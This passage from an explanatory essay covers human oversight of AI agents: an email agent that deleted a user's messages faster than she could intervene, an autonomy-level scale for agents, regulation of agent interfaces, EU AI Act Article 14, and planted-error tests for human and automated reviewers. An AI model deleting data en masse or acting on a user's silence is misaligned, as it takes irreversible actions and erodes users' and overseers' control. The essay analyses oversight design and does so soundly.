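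Deleting an email is in one way riskier than sending one, even though most mail programs keep deleted messages for a while, because the mistake is harder to notice. If the agent sends a wrong email, the client will probably reply, and the translator will learn about it. A missing email produces no reply, so she may not notice until long after the bin has emptied. The agent should therefore archive messages where it can, and show her what is in the bin before the mail program empties it. A limit on deletions in the mail software would also help. If Yue's agent had been able to delete only 20 messages an hour, she would have had more time to get to her computer and stop it.

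### Levels of autonomy for agents

The four actions give the translator four different roles, and a newer scale also classifies agents by the user's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, defines five levels. At level 1 she is an operator who directs the work and calls on the agent when she needs it. At level 2 she is a collaborator who plans with the agent and passes work back and forth with it. At level 3 the agent takes the lead but consults her about her preferences and expertise. At level 4 it involves her only when it needs approval or gets stuck. At level 5 she is an observer who can watch it or shut it off.

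The researchers treat autonomy as a choice for the designer, separate from how capable the agent is. This usefully corrects the assumption that a better model should automatically act more freely. A model might write perfect invoices, but that doesn't mean it should send them. The researchers also suggest that an outside body could certify the level of autonomy at which an agent operates.

Certifying an agent at a single level is difficult because one product can operate at several, a problem Sheridan and Verplank's ladder also had. In the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of such systems, the entry *ChatGPT Agent* rates that product from level 2 to level 4. The user can take over and hand control back (level 2), the agent can ask her for feedback (level 3), and in some cases it can carry on by itself if she doesn't answer (level 4). That last case is close to the step on the older scale where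 silence counts as consent, so calling the user an "approver" can overstate her control. A certificate would have to give a level for each kind of action and state what happens when the user doesn't respond.

### Regulating the interface

Feng and colleagues propose regulating what the user sees and can press, partly because lawmakers already do this in other areas. Several countries, for example, require marketing emails to include an unsubscribe button, so senders have to build a system that carries out unsubscribe requests. Feng and colleagues' six patterns are visible reasoning, control transfer, watch mode, custom rules, a memory that the user can inspect and edit, and a sandbox, which is a closed-off environment in which the agent works.

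They advise regulators to begin with the features that companies have the least commercial reason to provide. Many developers already show an agent's reasoning because customers like it. Few show whether the sandbox is still secure, so a rule requiring that would change more. The same reasoning would favour rules on handbacks and on stop controls that work under load, since neither helps to sell a product.

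Feng and colleagues recognize that a required button can still be useless. They want independent evaluators to check that a feature behaves as it should, and tests of how it affects users. Many people click "accept" on Europe's website consent banners to make them go away, and they could respond to a legally required approval prompt in the same way.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to stop the system safely. The article mentions automation bias, the tendency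 to rely too much on what a machine proposes. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other features, two people generally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

The article covers only high-risk systems, so it probably wouldn't apply to the translator's email agent. It could apply if an employer used the same agent to filter job applications, since recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and allowing until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The date that applies to a developer depends on the outcome of that proposal.

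Suppose the employer's agent proposes to reject 1,000 applicants, and a recruiter has to approve each rejection. She formally oversees the system because she can override every rejection, but that power doesn't show how many mistakes she will catch. If 50 of the rejections are wrong, and she catches them at the same rate as Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, she will catch about seven. Recruiters may do better, because applicants' careers are at stake and recruiters know the job, or they may do worse, because a wrongly rejected application looks much less alarming than a destructive command.

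Besides catching errors, approval may make clear who is responsible and respect the principle that a person should decide about another person. But holding a recruiter responsible does little for the rejected applicants if she had four seconds for each of them, and it is unfair to her. The article requires oversight to be effective, which a button alone can't guarantee. The Act also requires employers who use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

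Regulators could ask for evidence from tests with planted errors. An evaluator would add fictional applicants whom the agent has wrongly marked for rejection and count how many of those rejections the recruiter reverses. The evaluator would also have to count how many correct proposals the recruiter overturns. Airport security runs a similar test by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. People may work harder when they expect such tests, which benefits oversight as long as the tests continue.

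If the recruiter fails the test, an automated reviewer can't completely replace her, because Article 14 requires oversight by people. But Anthropic's reviewer caught far more of the planted commands than people did, so an automated reviewer could still check every proposal and leave her with fewer cases and more time for each. She could approve the criteria before the agent starts, read the doubtful applications in full, and review a random sample of the rest.
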